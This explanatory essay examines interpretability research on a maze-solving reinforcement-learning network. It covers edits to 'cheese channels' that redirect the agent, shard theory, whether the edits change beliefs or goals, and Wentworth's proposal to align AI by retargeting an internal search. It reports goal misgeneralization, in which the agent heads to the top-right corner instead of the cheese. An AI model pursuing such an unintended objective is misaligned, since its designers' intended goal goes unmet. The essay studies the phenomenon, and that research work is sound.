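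This is why the plots can be used to test whether the agent's priorities change with its position in the maze, as Grietzer suspects. Grietzer points out that statistics from one square per maze, such as the regression on decision squares, can't test this. The plots can also show whether the effect of an edited target depends on the mouse's position. If the edit attracts the mouse only from nearby, the arrows close to the target will lead toward it, while those closer to the start will lead elsewhere.

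### An illustrative maze

The 5×5 maze below is an illustration that follows the rules of the game's maze generator. It does not come from the experiments. Each `#` is a wall and each dot is an open square. S is the mouse's starting square, T is the target, F is a fork, E is the end of a dead end, and K is the top-right corner.

```
. . . . K
. # # # .
F . E # .
. # # # .
S # T . .
```

The target is two squares to the right of the start, but the route takes fourteen moves. It goes up the left side, across the top, down the right side and back along the bottom.

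Six of those moves increase the mouse's straight-line distance from T. A mouse that always made the open move ending closest to T would never get past the first two squares. It would step up from S, its only open move, and then step back down. This rule is too crude to be a serious rival explanation of the mouse's behavior, since *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* reports that the unedited mouse only very rarely gets stuck in an unexpected part of a maze.

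A more plausible rule is to follow corridors away from the start and use straight-line distance only at forks. At F, the square to the right is $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ squares from T, while the square above is $\sqrt{13}\approx3.6$ squares away. An agent using this rule therefore turns right and ends up at E, two squares above T with a wall in between.

| Rule | Move at F | Where the mouse ends up |
|---|---|---|
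| Follow the route to T | Up | T, after 14 moves |
| Take the branch that looks closer to T | Right | E |
| Go to the top-right corner as usual | Up | K |

F is the only square on the route where the route follower and the straight-line follower make different moves. At every other square the mouse only has to keep going, so getting those thirteen of the fourteen moves right would be no evidence that it was using the route.

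Small changes to the walls can remove the disagreement. If we opened the wall between E and T and closed the top row just to the right of its left-hand end, the correct move at F would be to go right. Both followers would then reach T in six moves, and we couldn't tell from their success which rule each had used.

The mouse's usual attraction to the top right complicates the test. A mouse heading for K also goes up at F. It differs from the route follower only at K, where it stops instead of continuing down the right side. At an ordinary fork, with two branches besides the way back, one choice can rule out both alternatives only if the branch that looks closer to the target is also the one that leads to the top right.

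A proper test would need the same arrangement in larger mazes. Training placed cheese all over 5×5 mazes, so no target in a maze that size would be unfamiliar. E and T are also only about 1.3 activation positions apart, so it is hard to aim an edit at one and not the other.

### The published cases

Mini and colleagues illustrate three successful examples of the single-number edit. In each, the mouse must have taken the target's branch where the routes to the cheese and the target split, so the edit can evidently influence a choice at a fork. But the researchers don't classify the forks by which branch looked closer to the target or which one the mouse would have taken without the edit, so these examples don't settle which rule the mouse followed.

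The failures are more informative. A mouse that moved straight toward the target should often end up in a nearby dead end, blocked by a wall. When an edit fails, however, the mouse tends to go to the top right, still following corridors and choosing branches competently. This is evidence against straight-line drift as a general account of the edited mouse's behavior. It is weaker evidence about targets the edit does influence, because a mouse that ignores a target isn't using any rule to approach it.

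Mini and colleagues repeated these edits in fifteen additional mazes, which come close to the test we need. The mazes are all 13×13, and the researchers edited the same activations each time, so the start, the targets and the straight-line distances between them are the same in every picture. Only the walls and the correct branches change. If the mouse took the correct branch in mazes where that branch differed, a preference for the branch that looks closer to the target could not explain it.

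However, Mini and colleagues do not group the results by correct branch. They also draw the most probable path, so a branch with a probability of 0.51 looks the same as one with 0.99.

Their 36 examples of copying cheese channels from another maze are less useful here, because the mouse usually went to the top right whichever corner the copied activations marked. The smallest mazes, which are 3×3, consist of four cells joined in a single line, so the mouse can only have a choice of branch on its starting square.

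Turner's top-right vector provides the best evidence that an edit can change moves that would otherwise trap the mouse in a dead end. In seed 0, the unedited mouse settles in a dead end, and adding the vector keeps it from ending up there. In seed 22, the unedited mouse also heads into a dead end, while the edited arrows lead towards the top right.

However, these examples required few new turns. Most of the change in seed 0 was in the upper-right quarter of the maze, since the earlier part of the route already led toward the destination. The destination was also close to where the network had found cheese in training. In seed 28, the seed 0 vector seemed only to push the mouse up and then right.

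It is more surprising that a vector from a tiny maze drew the mouse to the middle of seed 60, because Turner describes the mouse as navigating there competently. The mouse doesn't usually go to the middle, so the result suggests that an edit can do more than strengthen an existing tendency. But the route to the top right may pass close to the middle, in which case the mouse would have needed few unusual turns to get there.

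### Whether the network can find a route to a new place

Experiments with real cheese show more clearly that walls affect the mouse's choices. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* compared two mazes that differed in the position of a single wall. In one, the mouse had to go up to get the cheese, and in the other it had to go right. The activations of the "go up" channel in the last convolutional layer summed to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. In a rotated version of the pair, the channel's sums were 35.3 and 2.4.

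Straight-line distance can't explain this difference, because moving the wall didn't change that distance. By the last convolutional layer, the network had evidently combined the position of the cheese with at least some information about the route. The hand-altered mazes with longer routes to the cheese also support this conclusion. Grietzer also tried the opposite test, changing the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese while leaving the route alone, but such mazes are harder to make and the results were mixed.

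The network also had to follow routes in training, which continued until it reached the cheese in nearly every episode, including in large mazes where many branches lead the wrong way. But the cheese was always near the top right, so the network could have learned features of routes to that region without learning to find a route to an arbitrary square.

An edited target makes the task harder because the edit comes late in the network, with only seven convolutions left before the fully connected layer. Together with the pooling step, those convolutions can spread the signal from an edited activation about 19 squares in any direction.

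That is far enough to reach the mouse in many mazes, but not to trace a long, winding route one square at a time. To find such a route, the network would need shortcuts, such as summaries of the walls that earlier layers had computed. The fully connected layer could then combine these with the target's position. In a reply to a reader of Grietzer's analysis, Turner wrote that search is very awkward to represent in deep convolutional networks. He basically ruled out such a network learning an explicit path-finding algorithm without substantial changes to its design.

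Earlier layers could also make the edit less effective. If they have already combined the real cheese's position with the walls around it, the result may be stored in channels that the edit doesn't change. The network would then have a new target location but route information based on the old one.

The one-wall comparison could test this. A researcher could remove the cheese from both mazes, edit the same activation in each to mark where the cheese was, and check whether the mouse's move still changes from up to right. If it does, the later layers can combine an edited location with the walls. If the mouse makes the same move in both mazes, the edit probably just pulls it in a direction.

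### Arriving at an empty target

Mini and colleagues report no measurements of what the mouse does after it reaches a target without cheese. Their path score covers standing still only when the target is the starting square, and they don't report those cases separately.

There is little reason to expect the mouse to stop on the target square. During training, reaching the cheese ended the episode, so the network never had to choose a move with the mouse already on the cheese, and standing still never earned it a reward. After an edit, the mouse might step off the target, return because the edit is still in place, and step off again. It might also walk past the target, especially if the target is in the middle of a corridor that leads to the top right.

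These possibilities affect what we mean by sending the mouse to a square. A mouse that keeps returning to the target is attracted to it, while one that passes through once may only have been following a path that included it. A reader of Mini and colleagues' online account suggested calculating the mouse's long-run behaviour, which would distinguish the two cases by giving the share of time the mouse eventually spends on each square.

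### Counting choices at forks

One well-documented case of an edited mouse taking the correct branch with high probability, at a fork where both straight-line distance and its usual habit favoured the other branch, would show that an edit can produce that choice. Selected cases can't show how often this happens, however many there are. A 13×13 maze has 97 possible targets, and even a straight-line follower would reach many of them, so someone could pick out several impressive arrivals without learning which rule the mouse was using.

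A count would start with every combination of a target and a fork on the route to it. The useful combinations are those where the correct branch is neither the one that looks closer to the target nor the one the unedited policy prefers. If $Q$ is the set of these combinations, $\pi$ the unedited policy and $\pi'_g$ the policy edited to mark target $g$, the average effect of the edit is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(s,g)\in Q}\big[\pi'_g(a_{s,g}\mid s)-\pi(a_{s,g}\mid s)\big],$$

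where $a_{s,g}$ is the correct move from fork $s$ to target $g$. A positive $\Delta$ would show that the edit makes the mouse more likely to take the correct branch even where straight-line drift would lead it the wrong way. The average of $\pi'_g(a_{s,g}\mid s)$ itself would show whether the mouse usually takes that branch or only does so a little more often than before.

Forks like F in the illustrative maze would provide a complementary test, because the mouse's habit already favours the correct branch there but the other branch looks closer to the target. The edit should make the mouse choose correctly less often if it only pulls the mouse in a straight line towards the target, but not if the network combines the edit with the layout of the maze.

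Such a count might need no new experiments. To calculate their path scores, Mini and colleagues had to find the probability of the correct move on every square of every route in 100 mazes, with and without the edits. If they kept those probabilities, someone would only need to pick out the relevant forks. Many routes in a maze share the same forks, so the analysis should count each maze, rather than each choice, as an independent observation.

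*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* recorded which object an agent in Heist collected first in a cross-shaped maze, and varied which object was in which arm. Counting the first choices across these arrangements made it possible to separate a preference for an object from a preference for a direction. But each arm led straight to its object, so even the interventions that redirected the agent every time don't show whether it would have found its way around a wall. Testing that requires mazes where the branch that looks closest to the object is the wrong one.

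## Whether the channels are a goal pointer

A goal pointer in a neural network would be an internal variable that holds a destination and that the rest of the network uses to choose moves. A satellite navigation system similarly stores its destination in one place, so typing in a new address changes the route but not the map or the method for finding routes. If the eleven cheese channels were a goal pointer, editing them would give the network a new destination without changing how it finds a route.

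### What the hypothesis predicts

Let $G(s)$ be the activations in the eleven channels when the network receives the picture $s$, and let $W(s)$ be the activations in the other 117. The later layers have no other input, so we can always write the policy as

$$\pi(a\mid s)=F\big(a;\,G(s),W(s)\big).$$

This would be true of any eleven channels. The goal-pointer hypothesis adds that $G(s)$ encodes a destination, that $W(s)$ contains the information the network needs about the walls and the mouse, and that $F$ favours the next move on the route to the destination, whichever square that is. If so, overwriting $G(s)$ should be enough to redirect the mouse, any reachable square should work as a target, and the mouse should navigate there as well as it does anywhere else.

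Editing a single activation often redirected the mouse, but editing all eleven channels worked better, and moving the real cheese worked better still. The hypothesis allows for eleven channels, because the network could keep eleven copies of one location. But if the channels were plain copies, a large value in one should make up for leaving out the rest, and it did not. In their online account, Mini and colleagues also mention evidence that the later layers use channels 55 and 42 very differently. This evidence comes from integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each activation contributes to an output. The channels therefore seem to have overlapping but not identical functions.

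The prediction that any reachable square can be a target has the least support, since the edits were much less effective far from the mouse's usual path to the top right. But the mouse often fails to reach real cheese in those places too, so the results are still consistent with a weaker hypothesis, that the later layers take the destination from the channels only when it resembles those in training.

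It is harder to say whether the edits leave navigation skill unchanged. Mini and colleagues were surprised that they could control the policy by adding vectors to its activations, since training had never required it to behave coherently under such changes. When an edit fails, the mouse usually still walks competently to the top right, so the edit has not damaged its general ability to follow corridors. This doesn't show that the mouse can work out a route to an arbitrary edited target, and nobody has published the counts of its choices at forks that would settle the question.

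The definition also implies that a goal pointer should represent the place the mouse is heading for, whatever that place is, and existing results can test this. The mouse walks to the top right even in mazes with no cheese, where the cheese channels have no cheese to mark. In a large maze where the cheese is far from the mouse, the activations around the cheese cannot depend on the mouse's position, because information has not travelled that far by this layer. They therefore can't show whether the mouse will fetch the cheese or ignore it.

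This is strong evidence against the eleven channels holding the network's current destination. They record where the cheese is, and other parts of the network determine how much that location affects where it goes. At most, the channels could be a pointer for one of the network's tendencies, which is to go to the cheese.

### Several drives instead of one destination

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as redundant, distributed and retargetable, and do not claim to have found a single pointer. Several channels carry the cheese's location, the relevant circuits extend beyond the channels they found, and edits can partly change where the mouse goes. They also believe they were the first to pinpoint goal representations inside a trained policy network. They say the edits use the network's "internal motivational API", meaning inputs through which an outsider can steer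 existing machinery.

This reading comes from shard theory, a set of ideas about how training shapes an agent's values, which Turner helped develop. A shard is a drive that training has strengthened in certain circumstances and that becomes active again in similar ones. Replying to a reader who couldn't see what the maze results had to do with the theory, one of the researchers listed several claims, all of which appear in the comments on Mini and colleagues' online account:

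- An agent will have several goals, and the context determines which are active.
- One can predict which goals a situation will activate from the situations in which the agent earned reward.
- Each goal consists of smaller circuits, or "subshards", which one can influence separately.
- Thinking of an agent as having several contextual goals is more useful than thinking of it as optimizing a fixed objective.

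In the maze, the theory describes a cheese shard and at least one shard that draws the mouse towards the top right. The cheese channels supply information to the cheese shard, and channels 55 and 42 may belong to different subshards. The theory explains the failed edits better than a single goal pointer does. An edit changes the input to the cheese shard but leaves the pull towards the top right in place, so a mouse that doesn't respond to the edit goes there. The theory also explains why cheese has more influence near the top right, where the mouse found it during training.

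Turner found that the cheese and top-right vectors can be combined, with each keeping most of its effect. We would expect this if two drives could be adjusted separately. However, the top-right vector does not fit this explanation perfectly. Mini and colleagues hypothesize that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the top-right corner, and that adding the vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector should lower the priority, but subtracting it had almost no effect.

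In the comments on Mini and colleagues' account, one defender of shard theory argued that the result falsifies very confident versions of the view that reinforcement learning selects for reward-maximizing goals. The commenter reasoned that stopping at the corner often went unrewarded in training, so if training simply selected the goal that earned the most reward, the mouse would always go to the cheese, which it doesn't. Another commenter doubted that anyone held such a view, because it would imply that networks always memorize their training data.

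A more serious problem with the argument is that a policy of fetching cheese only from the top-right 5×5 squares would earn as much reward in training as a policy of always fetching it. The mouse's behaviour when the cheese is elsewhere therefore can't show that training failed to select for reward, though it does count against expecting the selected policy to have one simple goal that carries over to new mazes.

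The study *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* offers what it calls a wild guess about how the mouse's two tendencies could arise. The mouse may first have learned to go to the top right, because that brought it near the cheese, and only later to go to the cheese itself. Training would have stopped once the mouse was accurate enough, before the older tendency disappeared. Snapshots of the network taken during training could test this. If the guess is right, the mouse should go to the corner in early snapshots even when cheese is visible nearby, and respond to cheese over a growing area in later ones.

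A theory with several drives, each active under its own conditions, can fit many patterns of behaviour after the fact, so Turner's advance predictions are stronger evidence than the good fit. One of these predictions was that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after controlling for route distance, and the evidence for it was mixed. Shard theory describes this network better than a single goal pointer does, but the experiments don't show that the drives are distinct mechanisms. The direction signals in the last convolutional layer are at least as consistent with a looser collection of detectors.

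### A changed goal or a changed belief

A reader of Mini and colleagues' online account of the maze edits asked why they described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. The reader thought the channel was at least as likely to encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief should change when someone moves the cheese. Editing that belief could redirect the agent without changing its goal, just as someone who goes to the fridge for milk will go to the garage if we convince them the milk is there.

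If this is right, the researchers' summary that they "algebraically modified the net's runtime goals" is misleading. The edit would make the network detect cheese where there is none, and the network would go there because its tendency to go to cheese is unchanged.

Much of the evidence supports the objection, including some of the researchers' own descriptions. Mini and colleagues write that when they copied in activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere, the network behaved "as if the cheese were at that location". They also observe that the edited network sometimes doesn't go to the edited location, just as the original network sometimes doesn't go to real cheese. A mistaken belief about the cheese would have this effect, whereas writing a new destination directly into a goal pointer should redirect the network more reliably. The cheese vector also fits the objection, since subtracting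 it mostly hides the cheese from the network.

The earlier work that Mini and colleagues compare with their own also gives reason to doubt that the channels are a goal pointer. Jacob Hilton and colleagues had used small edits to blind an agent in CoinRun to objects in the game, a result that Mini and colleagues call conceptually similar to theirs. Kenneth Li and colleagues had edited a network's representation of an Othello board, which changed the moves it predicted. Calling the Othello edit a change of goal would be odd, because the network still predicted legal moves, only for a different board.

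The researchers gave two replies. Grietzer said that each channel is a "perceptual gate" to its own cheese-seeking computation rather than part of a general-purpose model of the maze. This would tie the channels more closely to motivation than a shared belief is. But a gate that opens when cheese is present still carries information about the cheese, so faking that information still gives the computation behind the gate false input.

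Another researcher questioned the distinction itself, using "cheese-seeking motivation" as shorthand for the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a place, which moves with the cheese whenever cheese is present. Under this definition, changing where the agent thinks the cheese is would be one way of changing its motivation. The researcher also argued that any motivation will turn out to consist of simple operations that don't look motivational on their own, so we shouldn't expect to find a separate part responsible for motivation.

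The best version of this reply starts from how we tell beliefs and desires apart in people. A belief serves many purposes. Someone who thinks the milk is in the garage will look for it there, tell a guest where it is, and avoid buying more. In the maze network, the cheese's location appears to have only one use, since setting channel 55 to zero seemed to affect only the mouse's attraction to cheese. If a signal's only effect is to draw the mouse to a place, there may be no fact about whether it is a belief or part of a goal.

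This is a good reply to the claim that the edits *only* changed a belief, but it doesn't establish that they changed a goal. The network was trained to find one kind of object for one reward, so training gave it no second use for the cheese's location, and we should expect a changed belief to be hard to distinguish from a changed goal. "The edit moves the apparent cheese" is the safer description because it describes the edit's effect without implying that the edit could make the mouse seek something other than cheese.

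In a follow-up, the reader explained why the wording matters. In an agent that makes complicated plans, editing a belief won't reliably produce a chosen behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket, because you would have to work out which false belief would lead the agent to do that. The reader thought other parts of an agent might allow such control, and reserved the word "values" for those. The researcher agreed about beliefs and added that the work was mainly meant to show how learned motivations are structured and what kinds of training produce them, rather than to control advanced AI by internal retargeting.

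The maze setup also makes a false belief unusually easy to maintain. A person who finds no milk in the garage will look somewhere else. The maze network has no memory, and the researchers repeat the edit at every step, so the mouse can stand on the empty target while the network's activations still represent cheese there.

The same issue affects how far the results extend to other systems. Mini and colleagues proposed the "algebraic value-editing conjecture", that adding or subtracting simple vectors can deeply modify a model's properties, such as how nice it is, without retraining. Turner's confidence that the technique could quickly remove or modify a language model's values was 60% early in the project, fell to 35%, and then rose to 65% after further results and related work. But subtracting a vector to hide cheese from a maze-solving network is weak evidence that subtracting a "deception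 vector" would make a model honest. The researchers themselves suggested that the cheese vector might be a neat trick that works when one obvious feature of the input affects decisions.

### An experiment to tell them apart

To distinguish a belief about cheese from a goal, we need an agent that sometimes has a reason to ignore cheese. We could train a network on mazes containing both cheese and a gem, with the background colour indicating which one earns a reward. Both objects should appear all over the maze during training, so that unfamiliar positions don't confound the result. We would then find the channels that track the cheese, edit them to mark an empty square T, and run the network with each background.

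| Background shows that the reward is for | If the channels record where the cheese is | If the channels hold the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Mouse goes to T | Mouse goes to T |
| Gem | Mouse goes to the gem | Mouse goes to T |

Only the gem mazes distinguish the two accounts. A mouse looking for a gem has no reason to visit a square just because the network registers cheese there. It would also be useful to try the opposite edit, copying in only the activations that depend on the background colour. If the mouse then switched from seeking the cheese to seeking the gem, wherever the two objects were, that would be a much clearer change of goal than anything in the original experiments.

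A less conclusive test would work on the existing network. Its value head estimates future reward, and the estimate should normally be higher when the cheese is close. A researcher could edit the activations to mark a square next to the mouse while the real cheese is far away. The estimate should rise if the edit makes the network register cheese nearby, but not if it changes only the destination, since the mouse is no closer to the reward. The value head can mislead, as it did in CoinRun, but this test would at least show whether the network uses the edited signal for anything besides choosing moves.

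An experiment on the Heist agent comes closest to such a test. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that zeroing activations kept the agent out of part of the maze. The agent still avoided the edited area after the objects were shuffled between the arms, whichever object was there. This edit acts on places and not on the apparent location of one kind of object, so in that respect it is closer to editing a destination.

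The researcher also trained probes to read the agent's current target and the direction it should move in. In the third convolutional layer, the probes identified the target with 99.3% accuracy but the direction with only 63.6%. By the second fully connected layer, target accuracy fell to 76.8% and direction accuracy rose to 67.3%. The Heist network seems to compute its target before its direction. But the keys still on display largely determine the target, so the probes may be reading the state of the game rather than a separately stored goal.

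An agent with several targets, like the one in Heist, has to track where they are and separately select one to pursue. The maze network never had to choose between objects, which is a good reason not to treat its cheese channels as a model of how agents in general store their goals.

### Retargeting a search

In 2022, John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposed a method for aligning an AI system, meaning getting it to pursue what its designers intend. The proposal assumes that the system contains an internal concept matching what its designers want it to aim at, such as the user's intention, and that it has developed a general-purpose search process that can work towards different targets. With good enough tools for reading and editing the system, its designers would find both and set the search process to aim at the concept.

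Wentworth argued that retargeting the search would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system pursues something other than its intended objective, because the designers would set the internal objective directly. They would still have to choose the right target. He did not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected that designers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a misaligned system could develop.

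Many readers disagreed about what counted as search, so *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) defined it as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for achieving it. The process need not generate complete plans at random and discard the bad ones. For example, a person planning a shopping trip may start with the free times in their calendar and then pick a shop near wherever they will be. One commenter objected that the definition was too broad because it would seem to include solving equations with a standard formula, which doesn't involve weighing alternatives.

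Critics also doubted that training would produce a search process that designers could retarget. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one argued that search takes more computation than heuristics, or shortcut rules, and that training would favour heuristics suited to one goal. Another said that if someone told the chess engine Stockfish to maximize the number of pawns it ever had, its stored endgame solutions and its rules for judging who is winning would be useless.

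Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment but not on the goal, and used a maze as his example. If we ignore the walls, the problem becomes easy, and its solution, the straight-line distance, gives a rough guide to the route between any two squares.

The maze results are compatible with both sides of this debate. If straight-line distance affects the mouse's choices, the network could be running a search guided by Wentworth's heuristic, or it could be responding to how close the cheese looks without searching. The failures far from the top right resemble the Stockfish problem, since shortcuts learned for cheese in one region would be little help in another. But they would also occur in a network with only learned responses to familiar pictures.

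Redirecting the mouse doesn't confirm the proposal, because the researchers did it without finding or retargeting a search process. Nobody has identified one in this network, and Turner considers an explicit path-finding algorithm very unlikely in such a design. The researchers also needed to find only the position of a single visible object, in channels laid out like a map, which is much easier than finding a user's intention.

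The failures don't refute the proposal either. It applies only to networks with a general-purpose search, so a network without one isn't a counterexample. The edits were also incomplete, because they left the pull towards the top right in place. But the failures do illustrate one critic's practical worry that the method needs very good interpretability tools and can't make use of weaker ones. When the researchers could edit only some of the relevant channels, the mouse often went to its old destination.

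*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) tested Wentworth's idea on a small transformer that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The researcher trained probes on the agent's activations to predict what it would do next, such as which item it would gather. These probes were accurate, but probes that used only the agent's raw observations were accurate too, so the activations seemed to contain no extra information about the agent's goals. Using the probes to steer the agent didn't make it pursue other goals.

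Changing the agent's parameters worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, then transferred the parameters that had changed most into the original. Transferring 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million parameters was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copies. The researcher concluded that the agent had partly retargetable "goal-conditioned reflexes", tied to particular goals, but no long-term reasoning that could be aimed at an arbitrary goal.

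The comparison with raw observations also applies to the maze network. Its input already shows where the cheese is, so finding that location inside the network is not evidence of a stored goal. The relevant evidence is that editing the location inside the network changes the mouse's moves. These edits fit the idea of a retargetable reflex well. The mouse responds to a cheese signal that researchers can move, but mainly in situations like those where it learned the response.

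Researchers have found much more direct evidence of planning in the network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing game. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes how this network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from their destinations. Where a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative develop. The Sokoban network is recurrent, so it can build up a plan over repeated passes, which the maze network can't do. But according to *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?*, the rules of Sokoban make retargeting infeasible. Wentworth's proposal needs a known planning process with an editable target, but researchers can't readily retarget the Sokoban network's planning process and know of no planning process in the maze network, whose target they can edit.
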